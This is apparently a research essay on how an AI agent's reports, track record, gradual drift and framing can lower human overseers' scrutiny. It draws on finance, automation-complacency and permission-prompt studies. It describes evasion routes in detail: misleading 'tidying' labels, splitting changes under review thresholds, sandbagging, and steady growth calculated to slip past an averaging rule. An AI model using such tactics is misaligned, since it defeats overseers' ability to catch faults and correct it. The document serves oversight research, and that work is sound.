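When a developer decides what to check based on what surprises them, their choices depend on whatever formed their expectations. Expectation management is behaviour by the party under review that changes an overseer's expectations and, through them, the overseer's scrutiny.

The definition requires the system to do something that changes scrutiny. The action could be writing a message or simply working in the same way for months. If an agent announces an odd step and the developer checks only what they would have checked anyway, the announcement is not expectation management.

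Almost any report changes expectations a little, so it helps to compare a report with another the agent could have given on the same work. Suppose an agent could label a change either "tidying" or "tidying, and removal of the login check". If the developer would open the change under the longer label but not the shorter one, the choice of label affects scrutiny. The definition covers both labels because it includes conduct that attracts scrutiny as well as conduct that deflects it. The third premise of the argument concerns only conduct that deflects scrutiny.

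### Lying, flattery, hidden ability and altered outputs

Both lies and true statements can manage expectations. "Tidying" may accurately describe 95% of a change and still lead the developer to skim the rest. An agent can also lie without affecting scrutiny, for instance by giving a false reason for a change the developer has already read in full. That lie may win approval for bad work, but it doesn't change how much of the work the developer examined.

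Flattery mainly affects how people feel. If a system calls a rater's question brilliant, the rater may read the answer as carefully as usual but give it a higher score. If the compliment also makes the rater trust the system and start skimming, it is expectation management too.

AI researchers call it sandbagging when a system hides its ability by deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging can also manage evaluators' expectations about the system's later work. If they conclude from a low score that the system can't write malicious software, they may stop looking for malicious software in its work.

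Surprise depends on the gap between an output and an expectation, so an agent can reduce it by changing either one. It changes the output if it splits a long change into ten short ones to keep each under the developer's length threshold, and it changes the expectation if it says in advance that this week's changes will be long. *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* (Bartov, Givoly and Hayn, 1999) makes the same distinction for companies, between "earnings management", which changes the profit that a company reports, and "expectation management", which changes the forecasts that people compare it with. The managers in Bowlin's auditing game changed only the output, by putting misstatements in accounts that auditors already considered safe.

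These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Checking whether an agent's statements are true will expose its lies, but it won't help when a true summary leads the developer to skip reviewing a change that needed it.

### Four routes

An AI system can change an overseer's expectations through advance forecasts, an accumulated record, gradual change and the framing of summaries.

In an advance forecast, the agent says what it will do or what will look odd, as in the earlier example of the supplier's new data format. Plans can have the same effect. A developer who compares the finished work with the latest plan may find no departure, even if the plan has moved far from the original request.

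A track record builds up without the agent saying anything. Each sound output makes the next one look more likely to be sound, so the overseer checks fewer outputs. The agent has to earn this trust through good work rather than wording alone, but the overseer may extend it to tasks unlike the ones that earned it.

Gradual change works when overseers judge each output against recent ones. Suppose a developer expects each code change to be as long as the average of the previous ten, and opens any that is more than 100 lines longer. The agent's changes have all been 200 lines long. If the next one has 500 lines, the developer opens it. But if each change is 15 lines longer than the one before, the twentieth will also have 500 lines, and the length rule will not have led the developer to open any of them. The average lags behind the latest change, but never by more than 82.5 lines. More generally,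 if outputs grow by *d* each time and the overseer averages the last *n*, the gap settles at

gap = *d* × (*n* + 1) / 2.

In this example, the rule misses any steady growth of up to 18 lines per change. A developer who kept comparing each change with the original 200 lines would open the seventh, which has 305.

Framing covers what a summary mentions first, what it groups together and what it leaves out. A summary can affect both what readers choose to examine and how they interpret it. It can also direct their attention elsewhere, as the warning about the asset accounts did with auditors in Luippold's study.

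An agent can combine several routes. A reassuring summary is more convincing after months of good work, and a series of small changes is easier to overlook if each has the same familiar label.

### Why the definition leaves out intent

The system doesn't have to intend any of these effects. A summary that sounds routine can lead a developer to miss a fault whether or not the agent chose the wording for that purpose. Intent is hard to establish, even in people, but a study can measure what overseers expected and what they opened without settling what, if anything, an AI system wants.

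Expectation management is intentional when the system represents what its overseer expects and chooses its behaviour because of how it will affect the overseer's scrutiny. This special case deserves separate attention because a system that plans this way could change its methods when the overseer changes theirs. A fixed habit would be easier to catch once the overseer knew about it.

Training could produce behaviour that is neither fully planned nor accidental. Suppose raters find fewer faults in work that comes with a calm, orderly report, so they score it higher, and training makes the system write more such reports. The system may not represent the raters at all, but the habit has spread because it reduced scrutiny, which would satisfy the third premise. If the habit had spread only because raters enjoyed calm reports, it might still reduce checking, but only as a side effect.

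### A test for hard cases

The definition covers much harmless and even helpful conduct, so a further test is needed to separate the acceptable cases from the rest. One test is whether the overseer would still endorse a communication if they knew how it affects their scrutiny. For example, they would need to know that they open 30% of the agent's changes on average but only 5% of those it labels "routine". They would not need to know which changes are faulty, because then they would have nothing left to check. The test applies to a practice over many outputs, since a single message may turn out well or badly by luck.

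An agent might truthfully warn a developer that it must switch off a security check for ten minutes while it moves a database. The warning makes the step less surprising, so the developer may skip a log entry they would otherwise have opened. Most overseers would still endorse the warning, because it tells them about a risk while they can stop the agent. If the developer found that they almost never examined announced steps, they would probably want the warnings to continue and start checking some of those steps.

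An agent with a deserved good record also meets the definition. Suppose it has done sound work for six months, and the developer now checks a tenth of its changes instead of half. Overseers would usually endorse the reduced checking, because it leaves them more time for less reliable agents. They might change their minds if they learned that the agent had earned its record by correcting spelling, and that they had begun to rely on that record when it worked on payment software.

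An agent that floods its report with minor confessions is harder to defend. Suppose it lists 40 small but real shortcomings, such as unclear variable names. The developer spends an hour on the list and concludes that the agent is candid, so they don't look for anything it left out. An overseer who knew this would ask for the most serious problems first. Expectation management is only part of the effect, since a long list also takes up the developer's time. The tactic might even backfire, as Luippold's warning did when auditors found errors in the accounts it pointed to.

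The last case is an agent that has learned a reassuring style without any aim behind it. If developers check its work less because of the style, this is expectation management. It fails the test if the agent sounds equally calm about good and faulty work, because developers then have no good reason to check less. The remedy, which doesn't require finding a hidden motive, is to change the style, perhaps by making the agent state its confidence in each part of the work and checking those statements against results.

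A weakness of the test is that it assumes overseers want to find faults. An overworked reviewer, or one whose employer rewards fast approvals, may welcome anything that shortens the list. In that case, the better people to ask are those who rely on the review, such as customers whose data the program holds. This problem is familiar in finance, where the people who form expectations often benefit from letting companies influence those expectations.

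### How companies guide analysts' forecasts

The best-documented human example of expectation management concerns company profits. Analysts at banks and brokerage firms forecast the profit per share that a listed company will announce each quarter, and investors compare the announcement with the latest forecasts. Much of the analysts' information comes from the company's managers, who also give "guidance" by telling analysts what profit to expect or hinting at it.

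Suppose analysts forecast a profit of $1.00 a share, but managers can see it will be 98 cents. If nobody changes the forecast, the company will miss it by two cents. If managers hint at a weak quarter and analysts cut their forecast to 97 cents, the same profit beats it by one cent. When forecasts start too high and finish low enough to beat, financial researchers call the pattern the "walk-down".

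Bartov and colleagues looked for expectation management in 76,265 company-quarters between 1983 and 1997. In each, they compared the announced profit with an early forecast and with the last forecast before the announcement. They reasoned that if forecasts changed only because of news, the changes should turn a likely miss into a success about as often as they turned a likely success into a miss.

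| How the company did against the last forecast | 1983–1993 | 1994–1997 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast was too high, but the company met or beat the last one | 29.9% | 44.6% | 35.7% |
| Early forecast was not too high, but the company missed the last one | 19.5% | 12.4% | 15.9% |

The first row shows percentages of the quarters in which the early forecast was too high, and the second row shows percentages of all other quarters. Revisions helped companies more than twice as often as they hurt them, and the imbalance grew sharply in the 1990s.

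Companies also had a financial reason to manage expectations. Bartov and colleagues compared companies whose profits differed from the early forecast by similar amounts. Those that beat the final forecast had share returns almost 3% higher over the quarter than those that missed it. The researchers also found that returns moved about twice as much with a surprise in the announcement as with an earlier forecast revision of the same size. A company could therefore lose less by getting analysts to lower their forecasts beforehand than by disappointing investors on the day.

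Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, asked whether forecasts became easier to beat when managers had more to gain. A manager who is about to sell shares wants a high price just after the earnings announcement. In the 1990s, managers received more of their pay in share options, and more companies barred them from trading in the weeks before announcements. A 1991 change in American rules also let them sell shares as soon as they exercised their options. Early forecasts were too high throughout 1984 to 2001, but the typical final forecast fell below the actual profit only in the 1990s, by about one cent a share.

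Many other things changed in the 1990s, so the researchers also compared companies with one another, using 53,653 company-quarters. Companies whose directors and officers sold more shares than they bought in the 20 trading days after an announcement had met or beaten the final forecast 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the other companies. The sellers' companies tended to be larger and more profitable, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for this. Companies that issued new shares around the time of the announcement were also more likely to have met or beaten the forecast.

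Managers may have other reasons to avoid missing forecasts. Richardson and colleagues confirmed Matsumoto's (2002) finding that companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits were more likely to meet or beat forecasts. The same was true of companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds.

### Innocent explanations

Richardson and colleagues could not observe what managers intended or what they told analysts. Their main result could also have a simpler explanation, that insiders sell when unexpectedly good profits have pushed up the share price. To address this, the researchers looked only at quarters in which profits fell short of analysts' first forecast. The company still met or beat the final forecast in 27% of these quarters if insiders then sold shares, compared with 21% if they did not.

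This fits guidance better than luck, but the difference is modest. Even when insiders sold, nearly three-quarters of the forecasts that started too high also ended too high. Insiders may also have sold because a late surprise raised the price, whether or not they had caused the surprise.

In *Expectations management and beatable targets*, Cotter, Tuna and Wysocki (2006) examined managers' public guidance from 1995 to 2001, so they did not have to infer that managers had given it. Managers were more likely to give guidance when analysts' first forecasts were optimistic. Analysts reacted quickly, and their final forecasts were more likely to be ones the company could meet or beat when managers had given guidance. In a separate survey, cited by Richardson and colleagues, companies whose managers said they actively guided analysts were less likely to fall short of forecasts.

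Honest guidance would also bring down a forecast that was too high. A manager who expects 98 cents when analysts expect $1.00 has good reason to correct them, and may face a lawsuit for staying silent. Honesty alone would not explain why the final forecast is so often slightly too low, but analysts might overreact to an honest warning and cut their forecasts too far. The studies make it likely that managers deliberately guide analysts towards beatable forecasts as a general practice, although they can't show that this happened in any particular quarter.

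Investors may also have a sensible reason to reward companies that beat forecasts, since Bartov and colleagues found that these companies did better afterwards. Among companies that had beaten the early forecast, those that also beat the last one earned a return on assets of 5.7% the following year, while those that missed it earned 2.9%. In the version published in 2002, Bartov and colleagues report that this link was only slightly different when companies had probably beaten the forecast by managing earnings or expectations. The link might explain why investors care about the last forecast, but it doesn't explain why that forecast is so often too low.

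### Why analysts go along with it

Analysts may accept guidance because they depend on managers for information and because their employers may want the company's business. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please managers gave guidance more weight than its credibility and usefulness justified. They did this, for example, before share offerings, when the company would need a bank to sell the new shares. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks benefited by winning the work.

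A later study by Berger, Ham and Kaplan covered 8,860 analysts over 71 quarters, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The analysts were about 50% more likely to lower their estimates of current earnings than to raise them, but they were more likely to raise than lower their share-price targets and forecasts of later earnings. This combination suits managers because it makes the current estimates easier to beat while keeping the company's prospects attractive. The researchers considered the pattern consistent with analysts catering to managers, though the revisions alone don't show why the analysts made them.

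More direct evidence about relationships comes from controlled experiments with groups of 47 and 34 analysts, which LeCompte summarises in *The Quarterly Earnings Forecast Walk-Down*. A good relationship with management made the analysts' early forecasts more optimistic and their final ones more pessimistic.

An analyst might therefore endorse guidance while knowing exactly how it affects their forecasts, even if investors who rely on those forecasts would object. The pattern has continued. Kiplinger's *Why You Should Pay Attention to Company Guidance* reports that 81% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index beat analysts' profit forecasts in the second quarter of 2025. It also quotes the view that many companies purposely set their guidance low.

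### What carries over to AI oversight

Guidance shows that a party under review can influence the standard it is judged by, even when the judges are professionals who know it has an interest in the result. The order of events also seems to matter, since investors reacted more strongly to a gap between profit and the latest forecast than to the earlier change in the forecast. A developer might make a similar mistake by noticing when an agent departs from its latest plan but hardly noticing when the plan changes. Keeping the original request beside the finished work would make this drift easier to see.

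The comparison fails in an important way because these studies measured forecasts and share prices, not scrutiny. They show that people influenced expectations for a reward, but not that anyone checked fewer of a company's accounts as a result. Beating a forecast may help managers avoid unwelcome attention, including lawsuits, but the studies did not test this. They therefore support the second premise, that the party under review helps to form expectations, much better than they support the claim that doing so changes what people examine.

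The goals may also differ. Managers want a small pleasant surprise, whereas an agent whose training had favoured avoiding scrutiny would do best with no surprise. A company must announce its profit on a known date, when investors compare it with the forecast. But a developer may never open a change that an agent called routine, so a misleading label can go undiscovered for much longer than a misleading forecast.

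Motives are also easier to identify in companies than in AI agents, because researchers can see when managers sell shares and work out what they stood to gain. An agent doesn't own shares, and the human evidence can't show whether its training rewards anything similar, because that depends on how raters and automatic signals responded to the agent's work.

### Approving gradual exaggeration

Experiments on dishonest estimates offer some evidence for the gradual route. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied whether people are more willing to accept another person's unethical behaviour when it worsens gradually. According to Reliable Plant's *Study*, a press account of the research, they ran four experiments with 330 people. The participants, acting as approvers, saw pictures of jars of pennies and accepted or rejected estimates of how much money the jars held.

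The approvers learned that both they and the estimators would earn more if they approved higher estimates, but that they risked a penalty for approving a gross exaggeration. The estimates rose gradually in some cases and abruptly in others. Reliable Plant reports that approvers were much less likely to notice the exaggeration when it developed gradually.

One explanation is that approvers compared each estimate with the previous one instead of with the jar. The developer in the earlier example makes the same mistake by comparing each change with the average of the last ten. Approvers may also have noticed the exaggeration and found small steps easier to excuse. The promise of higher pay would have encouraged them to accept high estimates in general, but it doesn't readily explain why they were stricter about sudden jumps.

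These findings also need caution because other researchers have since accused Gino of falsifying data in several later papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, includes a page on the 2009 experiments. The accusations do not show that anything is wrong with those experiments, but relying heavily on the experiments without independent replications would be unwise.

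Even if the results are sound, they address only part of the problem. As in code review, people repeatedly approved work from the same source and had something to gain by approving it. But they looked at every jar and every estimate, so the experiments tested how people judge the work they see, not how they choose which work to inspect. An overseer who inspects only a few outputs has fewer chances to notice a slow change. However, an agent's early work usually remains on file, so the overseer may be able to compare its latest output with that work, which the approvers could not do.

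## How a good record makes people check less

The approvers in Gino and Bazerman's experiments looked at every jar of pennies, but someone who oversees an AI system that has worked well for months may stop looking. The argument's second premise is that a system's record and reports help form its overseers' expectations. If this is true of the record, we would expect people to check a system less after it has proved reliable.

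### Complacency, bias and fatigue

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. For example, a complacent developer stops opening an agent's test results because they have always been fine. Automation bias affects what people conclude from evidence they have seen. They accept an automated system's suggestion over contrary evidence, as when a developer sees a failed test but believes the agent's note that the test is faulty.

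Fatigue is a loss of attention through long or repetitive work. A tired developer would miss faults in anyone's code, even code from a colleague with a poor record. People can also lose the skill to check. Bainbridge (1983) called it an irony of automation that operators become less prepared to step in as the system does more. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's work to AI agents.

All of these make people miss faults, so a count of missed faults alone can't show that a good record was the cause. To show that, a study has to vary the record while keeping the length and difficulty of the work the same.

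### Monitoring a steady machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 volunteers on a PC flight simulator. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some volunteers, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

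After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the constant routine caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for the volunteers whose routine kept changing. Everyone worked through the same four half-hour sessions, so time on the task can't explain the difference.

When monitoring was the volunteers' only job, they caught failures very efficiently regardless of how the routine behaved. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do at the same time, as a developer does when approving an agent's actions while writing other code. An auditor whose only job is checking may be less prone to it.

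The constant condition included routines that missed many malfunctions as well as routines that missed few, so the comparison shows that people check a system less when its reliability is steady. It doesn't show whether they also check less when reliability is high. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested the level of reliability more directly and found that people monitored demanding displays less well as the automation became more reliable. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

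### Missing what is rare

As an agent improves, its faults become rarer, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

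Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The searches that produce it are closer to code review than the flight simulation is, because searchers can take as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts these searches with older studies of vigilance, in which people had to catch a brief signal. A medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, and so does a code change.

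*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. But in the experiment reported in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither experts nor novices missed rarer lesions more often, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The largest review so far, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished between people missing a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings and missing it because they demand too much evidence before reporting it. Rarity had no reliable effect on people's ability to tell targets from their surroundings, but it made them demand much more evidence, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals showed no reliable difference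 from novices.

The true effect may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which searchers also fixed their eyes on fewer objects in each image as targets became rarer, and decided sooner that nothing was there. This is direct evidence about reading, the second stage of scrutiny.

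The effect can depend on how rare each kind of target is. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who regularly catches an agent's ordinary bugs might similarly miss a kind of fault they have rarely seen.

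Expectation seems to cause much of this. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each image whether they had been right, which kept reminding them that targets were rare. They also describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told searchers that they had missed some targets. The searchers then found more of the real targets, although these were as rare as before. The experimenters changed what people expected, and scrutiny changed with it. However, they made people more watchful rather than less, and the experiment did not involve an AI system.

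Developers also get misleading feedback. If they approve a change and nothing visibly breaks, they seem to have been right, even if the change contains a fault that nobody has found.

### One dangerous prompt

Anthropic tested something similar with a coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Most of these requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people would notice a harmful one, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study.

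The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Once in each session, the researchers made a permission prompt show an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor noted how the tester responded. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

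| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, only six more than the automated check stopped alone. But these commands were meant to be obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

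The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed the same.

### What one planted command can show

Using only one dangerous command per person helps because someone who catches a planted command will probably check the next prompt more carefully, so a second one would test a more suspicious reviewer. With more than a thousand testers, the overall rate is also unlikely to be far off by chance.

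Each tester saw only one command, some early and others late, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and can't show how any individual's attention changed. Anthropic does not report whether the timing was random. If the sessions with the most prompts belonged to people who clicked through quickly, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers.

The test environment could have influenced the results in either direction. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. But the participants had no files of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real harm. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out.

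Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A record built up during the session can't explain most of those misses. The testers may have brought habits from other tools, failed to understand the commands or cared little about a project that wasn't theirs. Only the later decline in the share they caught, about 12 percentage points, bears on the second premise.

Data from ordinary use suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. This could mean that users are less attentive, that the agent makes fewer bad requests, or both. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check included an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was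 serious enough to damage a live system. But users chose their own mode and might have used different modes for different work.

Many users have stopped seeing some prompts. By June 2026, almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules covered almost anything the agent might do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users have gone from reading prompts carelessly to no longer choosing which actions to check. This could be because they trust the agent or because the interruptions annoy them.

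### Expectation or tiredness?

After fifty harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect another harmless one. Reading them is also slow and dull. Anthropic calls the resulting drop in checking "approval fatigue", but the study doesn't show that fatigue caused it.

People may also check less out of habit. In laboratory searches for rare targets, people sometimes press the "nothing there" key automatically and realise their mistake a moment later. When they are allowed to correct their last answer, they catch some of these errors. A developer who has clicked "approve" fifty times might also click it automatically, without being tired or having any opinion about the next command.

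An experiment could separate these explanations. If tiredness is the main cause, testers should recover after a break, even though they have still seen only harmless prompts. If expectation is the main cause, a break should help little, but an occasional prompt that clearly needs rejecting should keep them alert throughout the session. The flight simulation resembled the second test, since the volunteers whose automation kept changing stayed more watchful over the same length of time.

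Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They are evidently willing to disagree with the agent when they expect their opinion to matter. However, a plan often comes before the long run of prompts, so users may be less tired when they read it. They may also reject a plan only because they want something done differently, not because they have found a danger.

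The decline probably comes from a mix of expectation, habit and tiredness, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributes. The evidence that expectation plays some part comes mainly from the older experiments, which changed what people expected without making them work longer. In the permission study, people overseeing a current AI agent missed most of the obvious dangers, and missed more of them after a run of harmless requests. This isn't evidence that an agent steered anyone, because the agent didn't choose the dangerous command or arrange the harmless ones to hide it.

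### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed that paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive for employers as AI improves, a result they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives it in a more general form.

Suppose an AI system gets a task wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer can submit its answer unchecked, or check it at a cost of $1 in time and effort and correct any error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a reward *R* for every answer that turns out to be right. Without checking, the reviewer earns *R* with probability 1 − *p*. With checking, they always earn it. Checking therefore raises their expected pay by *pR*, and is worth the effort only if

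*pR* ≥ $1, or *R* ≥ $1 / *p*.

If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the reward must be at least $10. At 1% it must be at least $100, and at 0.1% at least $1,000. The employer also has to pay the reward on nearly every task, because nearly every answer is right.

Verifying a random sample of the answers doesn't solve this if pay still depends on accuracy alone, because a reviewer who never checks will pass almost every inspection. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. More elaborate rules of this kind may slow the rise.

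Their solution is to plant known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If 5% of the answers contain a planted error and the reviewer earns $20 for each one they correct, checking is worth $1 a task on average, however reliable the system is.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* suggests that, given the paradox, managers might sensibly delay a better system, let it run without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Oversight also costs less when the system fails in predictable places, because people then know when to look.

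In these models, reviewers care only about pay and effort. In practice, many people also check because they would be ashamed to let a fault through, or because colleagues depend on them, like the developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews who read every line. On the other hand, money may not fully overcome the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but that frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

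Yin and colleagues also assume that the reviewer knows the true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead studies workers who misjudge what an AI system can do and adjust their effort accordingly. This matters for expectation management because the incentive to check depends on what the reviewer believes the error rate is. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the reward is $100, so checking is worth $2 and costs $1. If the reviewer concludes from the system's record that the rate is 0.5%, checking seems to be worth only 50 cents, and they stop even though the true rate is still 2%.

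### When checking less is sensible

*Attention and complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) argues that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, and should look less often at those that rarely fail. Even someone who divided their attention in the best possible way would sometimes miss a failure because they were looking elsewhere. To show that a person was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less often than that.

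The objection has merit. A user who approves 97% of prompts may be right to approve nearly all of them, and we can't tell from that figure alone how many they should have rejected.

A simple calculation shows when a good record justifies less checking. Suppose it costs a developer $20 in time to check a change, and a missed fault costs $1,000. If checking always finds the fault, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a fault is above 2%. A developer who starts with no idea how reliable the agent is can use a rule from the mathematician Laplace: after *n* sound changes and no faulty ones, the estimated chance that the next is faulty is

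1 / (*n* + 2).

This falls below 2% after 49 sound changes. From then on, it would be sensible to stop checking.

The number of sound changes the developer would need before stopping depends heavily on the cost of a missed fault. If that cost is $100,000, checking is worthwhile until the chance of a fault falls to 0.02%, which would take 4,999 sound changes.

The calculation also assumes that the next change resembles the earlier ones. Suppose 950 of an agent's 1,000 changes are routine and sound. The other 50 affect the login system, and ten of those are faulty. The overall fault rate is 1%, so a developer who goes by the overall record would check nothing. But a fifth of the login changes are faulty, and at $1,000 a fault, checking one of them would save $200 on average for $20 of work. An agent with this record could get faults past the developer even though the developer's arithmetic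 was correct.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of work would help, but only if the developer checks enough changes of each kind. Otherwise the record starts to improve because they are checking less. Suppose 4% of an agent's changes are faulty, and the developer counts a change as sound unless they have found a fault in it. If they check half the changes at random, they will record a fault rate of about 2%. If that lower rate leads them to check only a tenth, the recorded rate will fall to about 0.4%, which seems to justify checking even less.

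None of this requires the agent to act deliberately. It may just be better at routine work, which is most of what it does. But a system that did act on its overseers' expectations could do what the managers did in Bowlin's auditing game and let faults through where its record has given people good reason not to check.

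## How far AI systems shape what experts expect and decide

Overseers form expectations of an AI system from its recommendations, plans, explanations and summaries, as well as from its record. According to the second premise, a system's account of its work should change what people expect to find in that work. The closest recent experiment with professionals measured a related effect, whether an agent's advice changed their decisions.

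### A preference set by a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) explains that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by asking 50 professional analysts to do a statistical analysis with Claude Code. All 50 practised causal inference, working out from data what effect something had.

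Each analyst worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had about an hour to estimate how much the service raised productivity and to recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. This involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with the options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
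|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust their productivity levels for other differences | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those using the service |
| How to weight them | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

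A competent analyst could defend either option, but the choice could change the answer. For instance, if the advice led farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare might rise while yield per dollar fell.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press account of the study, none of the analysts guessed that the agent had these instructions.

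On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it 50% of the time, because the coin flip was independent of their views. The analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, about 17 points, which could have been chance. But the first four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with only 50 people the exact figure may not be reliable. The result still suggests that an agent can affect a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, even if people resist its advice on the conclusion itself.

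### Analysts who had already taken a side

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Much of the 86% may therefore come from analysts who had no opinion beforehand and adopted the agent's.

The agent also changed decisions that analysts had already made. When it disagreed with an analyst's choice, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with about 7% when it agreed. These figures come from a minority of the decisions, since the agent usually gave its view before the analyst chose.

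Expertise did not clearly protect people. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. But a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Agricultural specialists might have had firmer views about how to measure a harvest.

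Afterwards, the analysts remembered their decisions well, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The others may still have been aware of its influence, since people who have to justify a choice normally give their reasons, not the name of whoever suggested them. But people can be poor judges of what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally, but the students admitted this and the estate agents mostly denied it. Interviews with developers, such as those by Dhanorkar and colleagues, may therefore understate how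 much an AI agent's account affects its reviewers.

### Fewer errors, and shared preferences

The analysts made far fewer mistakes with the agent than without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. Someone who cared only about avoiding errors would have been right to use the agent and probably right to trust much of what it did.

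The agent may have written better code than the analysts would have, so the low error rate doesn't show that they checked carefully. The low rate is also consistent with the coin-flip result, which concerned choices with no wrong answer. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors won't detect this kind of influence. An overseer could confirm every calculation in the report without learning that a different coin flip would probably have produced a different measure of productivity.

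In ordinary use, nobody randomly assigns the agent's preferences, but it may still have some. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. They warn that if many teams use the same model, its preferences could create a false consensus, including among people who review AI systems for safety.

A rough calculation shows how this could mislead a manager who asks two analysts for independent opinions. Suppose analysts without an agent would split evenly between two options, and each analyst with one adopts its preference 86% of the time. If both agents favour the same option, the analysts will agree with probability

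0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76,

instead of 0.5. The manager would see two experts agreeing and might take this as confirmation, although much of the agreement came from the model they both used.

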